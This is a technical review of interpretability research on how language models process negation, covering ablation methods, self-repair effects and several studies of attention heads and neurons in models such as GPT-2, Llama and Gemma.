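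They traced the inputs of the "hesitate" neuron by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Much of the difference came from three attention heads and one MLP layer. One head, near the start of the network, attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". It could therefore supply the neuron with information about "not". The MLP layer contains a neuron that normally responds to negators. In "I would not hesitate" it was active only at "not". In "I would always hesitate" it was active at "hesitate", perhaps because the verb itself implies not acting.

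The researchers only observed these individual neurons and did not ablate any of them to test whether the sentiment flip depends on them. They suspected that MLP layers are largely responsible for the flip, but did not identify the circuit that produces it.

### Choosing a replacement value

An internal ablation doesn't require giving the model fragments like "this is not", but it can create internal vectors that no real text would produce. The outcome depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the ablated part. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information that the part carried about the input, while what they call spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the text as a different text or leave later layers with contradictory signals. A measure of the part's importance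 should include the damage from deletion but not from spoofing.

Here is an invented example. A unit has the value 4 on half of all texts and 6 on the other half, and the model's output equals that value. The error is the squared difference between the outputs of the ablated and the intact model:

| Replacement | Average error |
|---|---|
| Zero | (16 + 36) / 2 = 26 |
| The mean, 5 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
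| The value from a randomly chosen text (resample ablation) | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |

All three replacements remove the same information, because none of the replacement values depends on the text. Replacing the unit's value with zero looks far worse only because the unit never takes that value.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant *a* that does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*ₐ(*x*), *M*(*x*)).

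Here *M*(*x*) is the intact model's prediction, *M*ₐ(*x*) is the prediction with the part fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. In the example *a*\* is the mean, but it can be another value when the later computation is non-linear. No replacement that ignores the input has a lower average error than *a*\*. This includes random replacements, because their average error is an average of the errors for constant values, and *a*\* is the constant with the smallest error.

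They compared the methods on a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They define the rest of the damage as spoofing, so about nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the replacement value. The choice of method also affects how components rank by importance. They used activation patching with different names in the prompt as a reference, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation but only 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

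*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the same problem when cutting a model down to the components needed for one task. Zeroing a component that the task does not need can disrupt later components that the task does need, so the reduced model had to keep more components than with mean ablation. However, Morcos and colleagues found zeroing less disruptive than mean ablation in their image classifiers.

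Directional ablation sets the sentiment activation to 0, but neutral text may have a nonzero activation. If neutral sentences average +2 along *d*, zeroing the direction gives later layers a slightly negative sentiment signal for every text. Adding the average back, as in *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d* + 2*d*, avoids this. The choice between zero and the average seems to have mattered little for the commas in Pythia-2.8b, since mean-ablating the whole vector and removing the direction gave nearly equal results, but there is no such comparison for the ablation at every token.

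Activation patching with a matched text also reduces spoofing, because the replacement comes from a similar sentence. If "very good" is the match for "not good", the inserted value still fits the rest of the phrase. But that value also carries information about "good", so patching does not measure the loss of everything the part contributed. Li and Janson add that suitable matches may be hard or impossible to construct for some tasks.

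### Later layers that compensate

A part can also look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed facts, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was its direct effect, which is how much the layer's output raises the logit of the model's top answer, as measured with the logit lens. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

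For most prompts and layers, the effect of ablation was smaller than the first measure. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. Dropout might teach a model to compensate like this, but this model was trained without it.

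Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads in several families of models, including Pythia and GPT-2, on general text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. Adding a fixed percentage to an ablation score therefore cannot correct for self-repair.

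Possibly 30% of the repair needs no change in any later head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a factor *S* proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the factor falls to some smaller *S*′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes, then

change in the logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · change in direct effect.

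If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises in a small Pythia model after zero ablation, which can shorten the vector considerably.

For two competing answers like "positive" and "negative", this final scaling changes the size of the logit difference but cannot reverse its sign, so accuracy is less sensitive to it than the logit difference is. Because the SST experiment removed the sentiment direction in every layer, later layers could not restore sentiment along that direction, although they could still use others. Removing a single head or neuron does not prevent later layers from restoring what was removed. A head may therefore carry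 "not" to "good" in the intact model even if ablating it hardly changes the prediction.

Newer models may compensate even more, because their layers partly cancel each other in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the vector at each token. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to add opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The strength of this correction varies roughly in proportion to what the previous layer added. Suppose one layer adds 10 units of some feature and the next removes 4. Ablating the first layer also eliminates the correction, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10.

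GPT-2 shows no such pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the flip at "doubt" in GPT-2 small. In Llama 3.1 8B, "not" was among the most corrected tokens, with more than 11 corrections per occurrence on average, compared with fewer than 8 for words such as "sustainability". Punctuation also had high counts. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections are common where a token's meaning depends on its context, as a negator's does. But "at", "your" and "City" had high counts too, and they did not test how the corrections at "not" affect the sentiment of the words that follow.

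## Disabling attention heads on "X that is not Y"

The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments did not identify which attention heads carry "not" to the word it negates. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Zhejian Zhou, Tianyi Zhou, Robin Jia and Jonathan May looked for the layers where this happens in models of about 7 billion parameters. They restricted which words the attention heads could attend to. Their prompts are factual, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which "dog" completes correctly and "frog" does not. None tests a phrase like "not good", so the results apply to sentiment only by analogy.

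### Suppressing Y or building "not Y"

Zhou and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how a model might answer prompts of the form "X that is not Y". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes words related to X and then suppresses those that have property Y. For example, it would promote animals in general and then suppress "frog" and "toad". Under the construction hypothesis, the model first computes a vector for the whole phrase "not Y", and this vector and X together promote correct answers. For example, the vector for "not gas" might promote "solid" and "liquid".

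A model might process "not good" by suppression, which would only weaken the praise, or by construction, which would produce something closer to "bad". Earlier studies of language models found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, which favours suppression, while some work in neuroscience favours construction.

### Wrong answers from models that respond to "not"

The researchers wrote 81 questions by hand and used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, on subjects such as animals, careers, foods and operating systems. Four wordings of each question gave 648 entries. Each entry has a negated prompt and a positive one in which "indeed" replaces "not". Each prompt has one correct answer ("dog" and "frog" in the example).

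The experiments used six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A model is accurate on a negated prompt if it gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog", and on a positive prompt if it does the reverse. The third measure, sensitivity, is the share of entries in which the logit of "dog" minus that of "frog" is higher after "not" than after "indeed".

| Model | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
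|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |

Sensitivity is much easier to achieve than accuracy. If "frog" leads "dog" by 6 logits after "indeed" and by 1 after "not", the model counts as sensitive even though it still gives the wrong answer. A sensitivity of 97.4% means that the preference nearly always moves in the right direction, but it does not measure how far. Part of the movement may come from "indeed", which could raise "frog" by stressing that the animal is an amphibian. A third prompt with neither word would separate the effect of "indeed" from that of "not".

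The pattern does not depend on the particular answer words. When the researchers used several correct and incorrect answers per prompt and averaged their logits, accuracy on negated prompts was 52.8–64.2% and sensitivity was at least 97.1%. When they replaced the answers with random tokens, fewer than 0.2% of 500 repetitions produced an average shift as large as the real answers did.

Zhou and colleagues think the models' accuracy of nearly 50% reflects a systematic preference for the positive answer that negation only partly overcomes, rather than guessing. Their evidence comes from versions of OLMo-2 saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, which guessing would not explain, then rose and levelled off. The model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage.

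### How attention-sink ablation works

To find out which layers promote the wrong answer, the researchers disabled attention with a method they call attention-sink ablation. The method relies on the fact that many transformer heads give most of their attention to the first token, which in these models is a marker that carries no information about the content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this keeps a model from mixing information between tokens too much. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector, the content that a head copies from it, is much smaller than those of other tokens. A head that attends mainly to this token therefore adds little.

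The ablation puts a head into this state in three steps:

1. At the position where the model will predict the answer, block the head from attending to every token except the first one and the current one.
2. Rescale the two remaining weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Let the head compute its output from these two tokens, and let the rest of the model run on.

Here is an invented head at the final "a" of the amphibian prompt, with a single number in place of each token's value vector:

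| Token | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| "amphibian" | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Current token | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| **Head's output** | | **1.36** | **0.23** |

Zeroing the head would set its output to 0, even if the head never produces that value. Sinking leaves 0.23, which this head would produce if no other position held relevant information. Sinking removes the information the head brings from other positions and keeps what it does with the current token. It also doesn't need the second prompt used in activation patching or the dataset averages used in mean ablation.

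On the negation prompts, the final token already gave these two tokens 63.9–79.5% of its attention, averaged over all heads and layers, so the change is mild for a typical head. This makes the ablation less likely to insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing is still possible, because a head that normally attends to "amphibian" on every such prompt may never be in the sunk state. Li and Janson also treat the first token as part of the architecture and leave its activations unchanged in their ablations.

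Sinking also avoids a programming mistake that is easy to make when zeroing a head's output, because it changes the attention weights instead. In a transformer, an output projection mixes the results of all the heads in a layer, and after that step no group of numbers belongs to a single head. The mistake is to zero the head's positions after this projection rather than before it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two methods. Their importance scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

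### Disabling the late layers

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues sank all the attention heads from a chosen layer through the last layer. They tried every starting layer and reported the one that gave the highest accuracy on negated prompts. They also used the logit lens, which stops the model after a given layer and reads an answer from the vector at that point.

| Model | Intact | Late attention sunk | Starting layer | Logit lens |
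|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 | 59.7% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 | 61.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 | 61.6% |

Removing part of the model therefore improved its answers. The researchers infer that some heads in the later layers take a shortcut by promoting words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" comes before it.

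At the best starting layer, the ablated model's accuracy on positive prompts was already close to the intact model's, so the information about amphibians had reached the final position before the disabled layers. This is evidence against a less interesting explanation for the correct answers on negated prompts, that the ablated model loses the information about amphibians and outputs a common animal. If that were the case, it would also answer "dog" on the positive prompts.

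The size of the gains is less certain, because the researchers chose the best layer by its accuracy on the same 648 entries they report. The maximum over 28 to 42 layers is likely to be somewhat too high. The entries are also not independent, since each question appears four times. If the four wordings always gave the same result, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 4 points. These problems can't explain the gains of 17.3 points for Llama-3.1 and 20.7 for Mistral. The gains of about 8 points for the two Qwen models and 3.1 points from the logit lens on Llama-3.1 are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove the selection bias.

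Even at the best layer, about a third of the answers to negated prompts are still wrong. The shortcut therefore accounts for only some of the failures, unless disabling the late layers also removes helpful attention.

Sinking the attention worked better than the logit lens for every model. This may be because the logit lens also skips the later MLP layers, which may help turn "not an amphibian" into a specific answer. It may also be because a vector halfway through the model is not yet in a form that the output step can decode well.

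### Layers that help and layers that harm

In a second experiment, the researchers sank the heads in only a few neighbouring layers at a time, again only at the final position. They used the version of the data with several answers per prompt, on which the models were more accurate, and kept the attention weights in all other layers fixed. Later heads therefore could not compensate by attending to different words, but later MLP layers still could.

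In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the disabled window was near layer 14 and rose above the intact model's accuracy when it was near layer 17. Much later windows made little difference. So the layers the model needs to handle negation are close to the layers that interfere with it, and the gain from disabling the whole second half of the model probably comes mainly from the first few layers of that half.

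The sharp fall in accuracy near layer 14 does not yet show that these layers do anything specific to negation. Sinking them removes all the information they bring to the final position, including that the prompt is about amphibians. The plots show accuracy only on negated prompts, so the fall could come from losing "not" or from losing "amphibian".

The same paper reports a more specific test, a form of activation patching. The researchers replaced the attention outputs at the final position with those from the matching "indeed" prompt and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. The inserted outputs still carry information about amphibians and differ only in what follows from "not" or "indeed". The same middle layers had the largest effect in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which is good evidence that information specific to negation reaches the final position in those layers.

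### From "not" to an answer

From these and other tests, Zhou and colleagues put together a mechanism with three stages.

In the early layers, attention moves information about "not" to the position of Y. The researchers recorded the vectors at the last token of Y, reduced them to two dimensions, and trained a linear classifier to tell the negated prompts from the positive ones. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate on held-out data. The token is the same in both prompts, so attention must have brought the difference from elsewhere. But the classifier could be detecting "indeed" as well as "not", and the paper does not test whether removing the direction the classifier uses changes the answer.

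Attention in the middle layers then carries a combined vector for "not Y" to the final position. The evidence for this is that the logit lens, applied to the attention outputs near layer 14, shows "solid" among the promoted words when Y is "gas", "America" when Y is "in Asia", and "inland" when Y is "located near the ocean".

Finally, MLP layers between about 17 and 25 promote specific answers that fit this vector. The researchers found these layers by measuring how much each one promotes the correct answer over the wrong one, and comparing the results between the negated and positive prompts and between the intact and ablated models. They then broke down these layers' outputs with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express a vector as the sum of a few learned features. One feature, found on the prompt about operating systems that are not open source, promotes "Win", "Windows"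 and ".exe". Another, found on the prompt about things that are not gases, promotes "metal" and "silver".

The features give the third stage only limited support. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts. For 8 of these prompts, they found a total of 13 interpretable features that promote a suitable answer. For the others, the features made no sense to a reader, or the attribution fell entirely on the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They selected features that favour the correct answer over the wrong one, so it was likely that some would promote words close to the correct answer. A feature for metals, for example, may favour "metal" without any specific connection to "not gas". The paper does not report ablating the features.

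*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, supports the first two stages. It found that the models first combine the negation with information about the relation, such as "the capital of". Then, in the middle and later layers, they pass the result to the final position.

### Is construction stronger than suppression?

The paper concludes that models use both mechanisms and that construction is more important. This ranking depends on a comparison of word lists. For each negated prompt, the researchers took the attention outputs of nine layers (10 to 18) in Llama-3.1-8B and listed the ten tokens that each output promoted most. They then used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to mark the tokens that point to "not Y". It marked at least one token in over 80% of the examples. In a similar search of the tokens that the outputs lowered most, over 30%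 of the examples had words related to Y, such as "Europeans" for "Europe".

One match among 90 tokens is enough for an example to count, so even a small error rate could produce a high figure. If the annotator wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated tokens, independently of each other, it would find a match in 60% of examples. With 2%, it would find one in 84%. Its instructions were to leave out doubtful cases, but they also included a worked example with a loose standard, which accepted "commercial" and "Remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable" because the first could relate to "unnatural" and the second to "not decomposing".

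The paper reports no control for this step. The test with random tokens covers only sensitivity. A simple control would be to give the annotator the tokens from the "indeed" prompts and ask the same question. If "solid" also appeared after "indeed a gas", its appearance would reflect the topic and not the negation. Another control would be to pair each list of tokens with the wrong prompt, to measure how often the annotator finds a match by chance.

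The number of matches was highest at layer 14, where disabling attention also did the most damage. Random errors would be spread evenly over the layers, so they cannot explain the peak. It could still come from topic words if most information about the subject arrives at layer 14.

The comparison between 80% and 30% has three further problems. The first is that "not Y" covers more words than Y. The annotator could accept any category incompatible with Y, such as "mammal" for "not an amphibian", and a model might promote such words simply because the prompt asks for an animal.

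Checking the ten lowest tokens is also an unreliable way to detect suppression. An attention output could lower "frog" enough to change the answer but lower dozens of meaningless tokens even more, leaving "frog" off the list. The researchers found most of the lowest tokens uninterpretable when they inspected the sparse features.

Third, the method misses suppression that comes from reduced attention. For example, a head might normally attend to "amphibian" and promote "frog", but attend elsewhere on negated prompts. The head then promotes "frog" less, but "frog" never appears in a list of lowered tokens because nothing lowers it directly. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports an effect of this kind. The models it studied paid less attention to the subject of the question when the prompt was negated.

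A more direct measurement, without word lists, would record how much the attention outputs near layer 14 raise the logit of "dog" and how much they lower that of "frog" when "not" replaces "indeed". The current evidence makes it likely that models build some representation of "not Y", at least where Y has an obvious opposite, such as "solid" for "gas". It does not show that this representation contributes more to the answer than suppression does.

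Suppression is incomplete in any case. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that when language models were instructed not to mention a concept, it was easier to recover from their internal vectors than when the prompt did not mention it at all. This also held when the instruction described the concept without naming it. Telling a model to avoid a topic differs from asking for an animal that is not an amphibian, but in both cases the prompt introduces the unwanted concept, and later heads could pick it up.

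Researchers also disagree about why models give the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues blame a competing shortcut in the later layers, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute repeated answers mainly to weak correction.

### Zeroing heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied single attention heads instead of whole layers. They used GPT-2 small, the model in which most of 27 negated words had changed sides along the sentiment direction. Their 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences use seven negators and eight templates, which cover subjects such as capitals, abilities, jobs and likes.

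They define a negation effect score for a target word *t* as

log *P*(*t* | affirmative sentence) − log *P*(*t* | negated sentence).

Al Mofael and colleagues count a score above zero as a failure, which seems backwards. A model that handles "not" correctly should give "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", and this produces a positive score. On the template about capitals, the average score was 2.04, so the target was typically about eight times less likely after the negation. The paper reports this as a 100% failure rate.

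To find the important heads, the researchers replaced each head's output in the negated sentence, one head at a time, with its output in the affirmative one. Most of the heads with large effects were in layers 4 to 6, and head 11 of layer 5 and head 4 of layer 4 had the largest. The researchers selected the heads using 938 pairs about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump") and tested them on 402 others, so unlike Zhou and colleagues, they did not use their test data in the selection. They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero at the last word before the target. This raised the score for all five negators tested, while zeroing random heads had no consistent effect.

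By the paper's definition, a higher score means weaker sensitivity to negation, so the authors conclude that these heads process negation. But they zeroed the heads only in the negated sentence, where a higher score means that the target became less likely. The heads had therefore been supporting "jump" after "cannot", and removing them made the effect of "cannot" look larger. The authors later suggest something similar, that the heads favour affirmative statements and that removing them can help the model respect the negation. This explanation contradicts their reading of the score and would make the heads resemble the shortcut attention in the larger models.

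Another result does not fit this account. When the researchers put the outputs from the affirmative sentence into the ablated heads, the score rose again. If those outputs carried support for the affirmative statement, they should have made "jump" more likely after "cannot" and lowered the score.

Zeroing the heads in only one of the two sentences also doesn't show whether they have anything to do with negation. In an invented example, "jump" has a probability of 0.20 after "can" and 0.05 after "cannot", for a score of log 4 = 1.39. Zeroing a head after "cannot" lowers the second probability to 0.04, and the score rises to log 5 = 1.61. If zeroing the same head after "can" lowers 0.20 to 0.16, the score with the head missing from both sentences is 1.39 again, because the head supports "jump" by the same proportion in both sentences.

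On an outside dataset, xNot360, the direction of the effect was reversed. Zeroing eight heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting the affirmative outputs raised it to 0.764. A change of 0.007 hardly needs an explanation, because it corresponds to a change of less than 1% in the ratio of the two probabilities and the dataset has only 360 pairs. Al Mofael and colleagues nevertheless suggest that in more varied text the same heads may strengthen the signal from words such as "not".

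The dataset is also a poor match for the score. Al Mofael and colleagues describe it as naturally occurring pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. However, *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023), by the dataset's makers, Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues, reports that the pairs were built from templates and that in 180 of them the second sentence does not negate the first. One such pair is a promise that studying hard will lead to passing the bar exam, and the same promise with "not" added to both halves. If all 360 pairs went into the average, half of them do not measure what the score is meant to measure. In the original test, GPT-2 labelled every pair as a negation.

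It is unclear where the researchers took the "slice" of output that they replaced when ablating single heads. For whole layers, they recorded the vector after the output projection. If they took the slice from there too, it did not belong to one head, because the projection mixes the heads' outputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* also recommends comparing selected heads with others from the same layers. In its own tests, five heads passed this comparison on held-out data, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust.

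GPT-2 small may be too weak for this question. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues found its accuracy close to random on artificial tests of logical negation and moved to the much larger Gemma-2-27B. They identified a small set of features in layer 10 of that model that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and could reverse the model's logical judgement by changing them. They used invented words so the model could not rely on associations between real ones, such as "amphibian" and "frog".

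## Why a model repeats its answer when the question is negated

When asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a large language model often answers "Madrid". In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues studied this failure in models trained to follow instructions. They concluded that such a model suppresses its original answer and promotes a favoured alternative, and that it repeats the original answer when the suppression is too weak. *How Language Models Process Negation* gives a different account, in which models mainly build a representation of "not Y".

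### How often models repeat themselves

The researchers took questions from six existing datasets: two about facts, two that require logical reasoning and two about images. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question. GPT-5.6 Luna then checked the grammar and meaning of every pair of original and negated questions and rejected 17% of them, mostly pairs with "never", which adds a meaning about time. This left 105,048 examples.

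Each model answered the original and the negated question separately. A repetition counts only if the model had answered the original question correctly.

| Model | Correct on original questions | Repeated the answer under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
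| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city (87–98% of cases).

On average, the open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, though the strength of this link varied between models. Repetition also depended on which answer a model tends to give to negated questions, a tendency Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital would be right for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, the model changed its answer less often when its original answer was also the one it tends to give to negated questions.

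A model may sometimes repeat its answer because it treats the negator as a mistake in the question, not because it fails to process it. Few people would ask "What is by no means the capital of India?", so a model may answer "New Delhi" as if the negator were an error. The benchmark cannot distinguish this from a case where the model detects the negation but fails to act on it.

### Restoring a value instead of deleting it

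The researchers used activation patching to find the parts responsible. They ran the model on the negated question but replaced selected internal values with those from the same question without the negator. The rest of the network still receives "not", so the replacement removes only the effect that negation had on the selected part.

They measured the result with a gap *g*, the log-probability of the new answer ("Paris") minus that of the original answer ("Madrid"). The gap shift is

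(*g*_negated − *g*_restored) / (*g*_negated − *g*_original).

If the gap is +3 on the negated question, −9 on the original question and 0 after the restoration, the shift is 3/12, or 25%. A shift of 100% would mean the preference had returned completely to its value without the negator.

Restoration can detect a kind of suppression that zero ablation misses. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Madrid" on the original question, but on the negated question it stops attending to "Spain" after "not" and adds nothing. Zeroing the head on the negated question doesn't change the logit, because the head already adds nothing to it. Restoring the head's output from the original question raises the logit by 2, the amount that negation had removed.

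For other parts, the result is ambiguous. The preference may shift because the model has lost information about "not", or because the restored value adds support for "Madrid". Zhou and colleagues cited this ambiguity as a reason to prefer attention-sink ablation, which inserts nothing from a second prompt.

### The path from "not" to the answer

The main experiments used Gemma 3-12B and 1,540 negated questions to which it had given a suitable new answer. The researchers restored what attention carried from one group of words to another, four layers at a time:

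| Information from | To | Layers with the largest effect | Gap shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The negator | Words for the kind of answer ("the capital of") | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| "The capital of" | The final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Other words | The final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| Words that identify the answer ("Spain") | The final token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| The negator | The final token, directly | – | 1.3% |

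"Not" therefore has little direct influence on the position where the model forms its answer. It acts mainly through the words in between, and affects "the capital of" early. The late effect of "Spain" instead comes mostly from attention weights, as the researchers found by restoring the weights and word contents separately. The model attends less to "Spain", while the information stored there changes little.

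### A shared negation direction

The researchers took the model's vectors at the final token and subtracted the vector for each original question from the vector for its negated version. These differences pointed in similar directions whatever the question was about. In layer 22, their average cosine similarity to the mean difference was 0.853.

Cosine similarities can be misleading in Gemma models because a few dimensions with very large values may dominate them. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) set such dimensions to zero before comparing negation directions. Without this step, a cosine similarity like 0.853 may overstate how closely the directions agree.

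Yoon and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by intervening on the model. On the negated question, they replaced the final token's vector *h* with *h* − β*d*, where *d* is the mean difference and β sets the strength. This shifts every vector by the same amount, whereas ablating the sentiment direction sets each vector's component along that direction to zero. The shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. At layer 24 with β = 1, the share of original answers rose from 4.6% to 41.8%.

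The result was similar in Gemma 3-4B, where the share rose from 13.8% to 40.1%, but not in the other two models tested at layer 24. The share rose from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B and stayed at about 19.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. Llama's result was largely due to testing the wrong layer. The effect peaked at layer 13, and the gap shift was 21.0% in a separate test on factual questions at layer 14. In Qwen, the gap shift was still only 5.0% at layer 16. So a single direction at the final token explains much less of the behaviour in Qwen than in Gemma.

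### Heads and neurons that change the answer

Yoon and colleagues next looked for the parts of Gemma 3-12B that respond to this signal. They ranked heads by how much their attention changed when the question was negated, and neurons by an estimate of how much their change in activation widened the gap between the new and the original answer. They describe three roles.

Some heads retrieve the original answer less when the question is negated. Head 13 of layer 31, for example, normally attends to words like "Spain" and supports "Madrid", but it attends to those words less after "not". Other heads support the general kind of answer, such as one that promotes "color", "colour" and "pigment" on a question about colour. Certain MLP neurons promote particular candidate answers, which tend to be the same whatever the original answer was.

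These are the effects of changing the selected parts, in units of natural log-probability:

| Intervention on the negated question | Original answer | New answer | Gap shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what head 13 of layer 31 takes from words like "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
| Restore five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Restore both sets | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
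| Double the change in the 256 neurons | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

Random sets of five heads produced a shift of only 2.1%, so the selected heads do matter. But restoring the best example of reduced retrieval by itself makes the original answer only about 14% more likely, and restoring all the selected heads and neurons still leaves almost two thirds of the gap.

The evidence for the second role is mixed. If a head supports every city, removing it should make both "Madrid" and "Paris" less likely. The researchers present head 8 in layer 25 as such a head, but when they removed its output, the new answer became less likely and the original answer became more likely (by 1.47). This head therefore seems to make the original answer less likely.

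The neurons also appear to suppress the original answer more than they promote the new one. The selection does not distinguish between these effects, since a neuron scores well if it raises "Paris" or lowers "Madrid". Restoration does not separate them cleanly either, because probabilities must sum to 1. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 and "Madrid" 0.02, adding 6 to the logit of "Madrid" alone raises its log-probability by 3.8 and lowers that of "Paris" by 2.2, which is close to the measured +4.05 and −2.47. Neurons that only suppress the original answer could therefore produce a similar result. When the researchers doubled the neurons' change, the original answer fell sharply and the new answer fell slightly. They acknowledge that this is mainly an effect of suppression, although they also found that the doubling favours the new answer over other candidates of the same kind.

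A further experiment tested whether the negation direction works through the selected heads and neurons. On 612 factual questions, subtracting the direction brought back the original answer in 56.6% of cases. The researchers then kept the direction out but gave these parts the values they normally have after "not". This reduced the share to 17.4%, which was 39.3 points lower than with random parts. The result is some of the best evidence in the paper because it shows that the selected parts can largely produce the effect of negation after the signal is gone. In Llama, the same step lowered the share only from 21.3% to 13.6%.

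Yoon and colleagues contrast this mechanism with accounts of human negation in which people first think of the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. The model's preferred alternative hardly depends on what it must exclude, which explains why it may still answer with a favourite such as "Paris" when a negated question about France rules that answer out.

### What goes wrong in the failures

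The same changes occur when the model repeats its answer, but they are smaller. Attention from head 13 in layer 31 to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Question difficulty alone does not explain this difference. On the 150 questions where the model succeeded with some negators and failed with others, the head's attention after negation was 8.5% in the successes and 16.2% in the failures.

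To test whether stronger changes would help, the researchers took 606 cases in which the model repeated its answer:

| Intervention | Cases that still repeat the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove what five heads take from words like "Spain" | 94.9% |
| Double the negation-induced change in 256 neurons | 58.6% |
| Both | 57.6% |

These five heads are the ones whose attention to these words fell most in training examples. Removing everything they take from "Spain" is a larger change than the model makes even when it succeeds, yet it corrects only about one failure in twenty. The model therefore doesn't fail mainly because these heads withdraw too little attention. Doubling the neurons' change corrects many more failures, but more than half remain. In the other three models, the combined intervention left 54–67% of repetitions.

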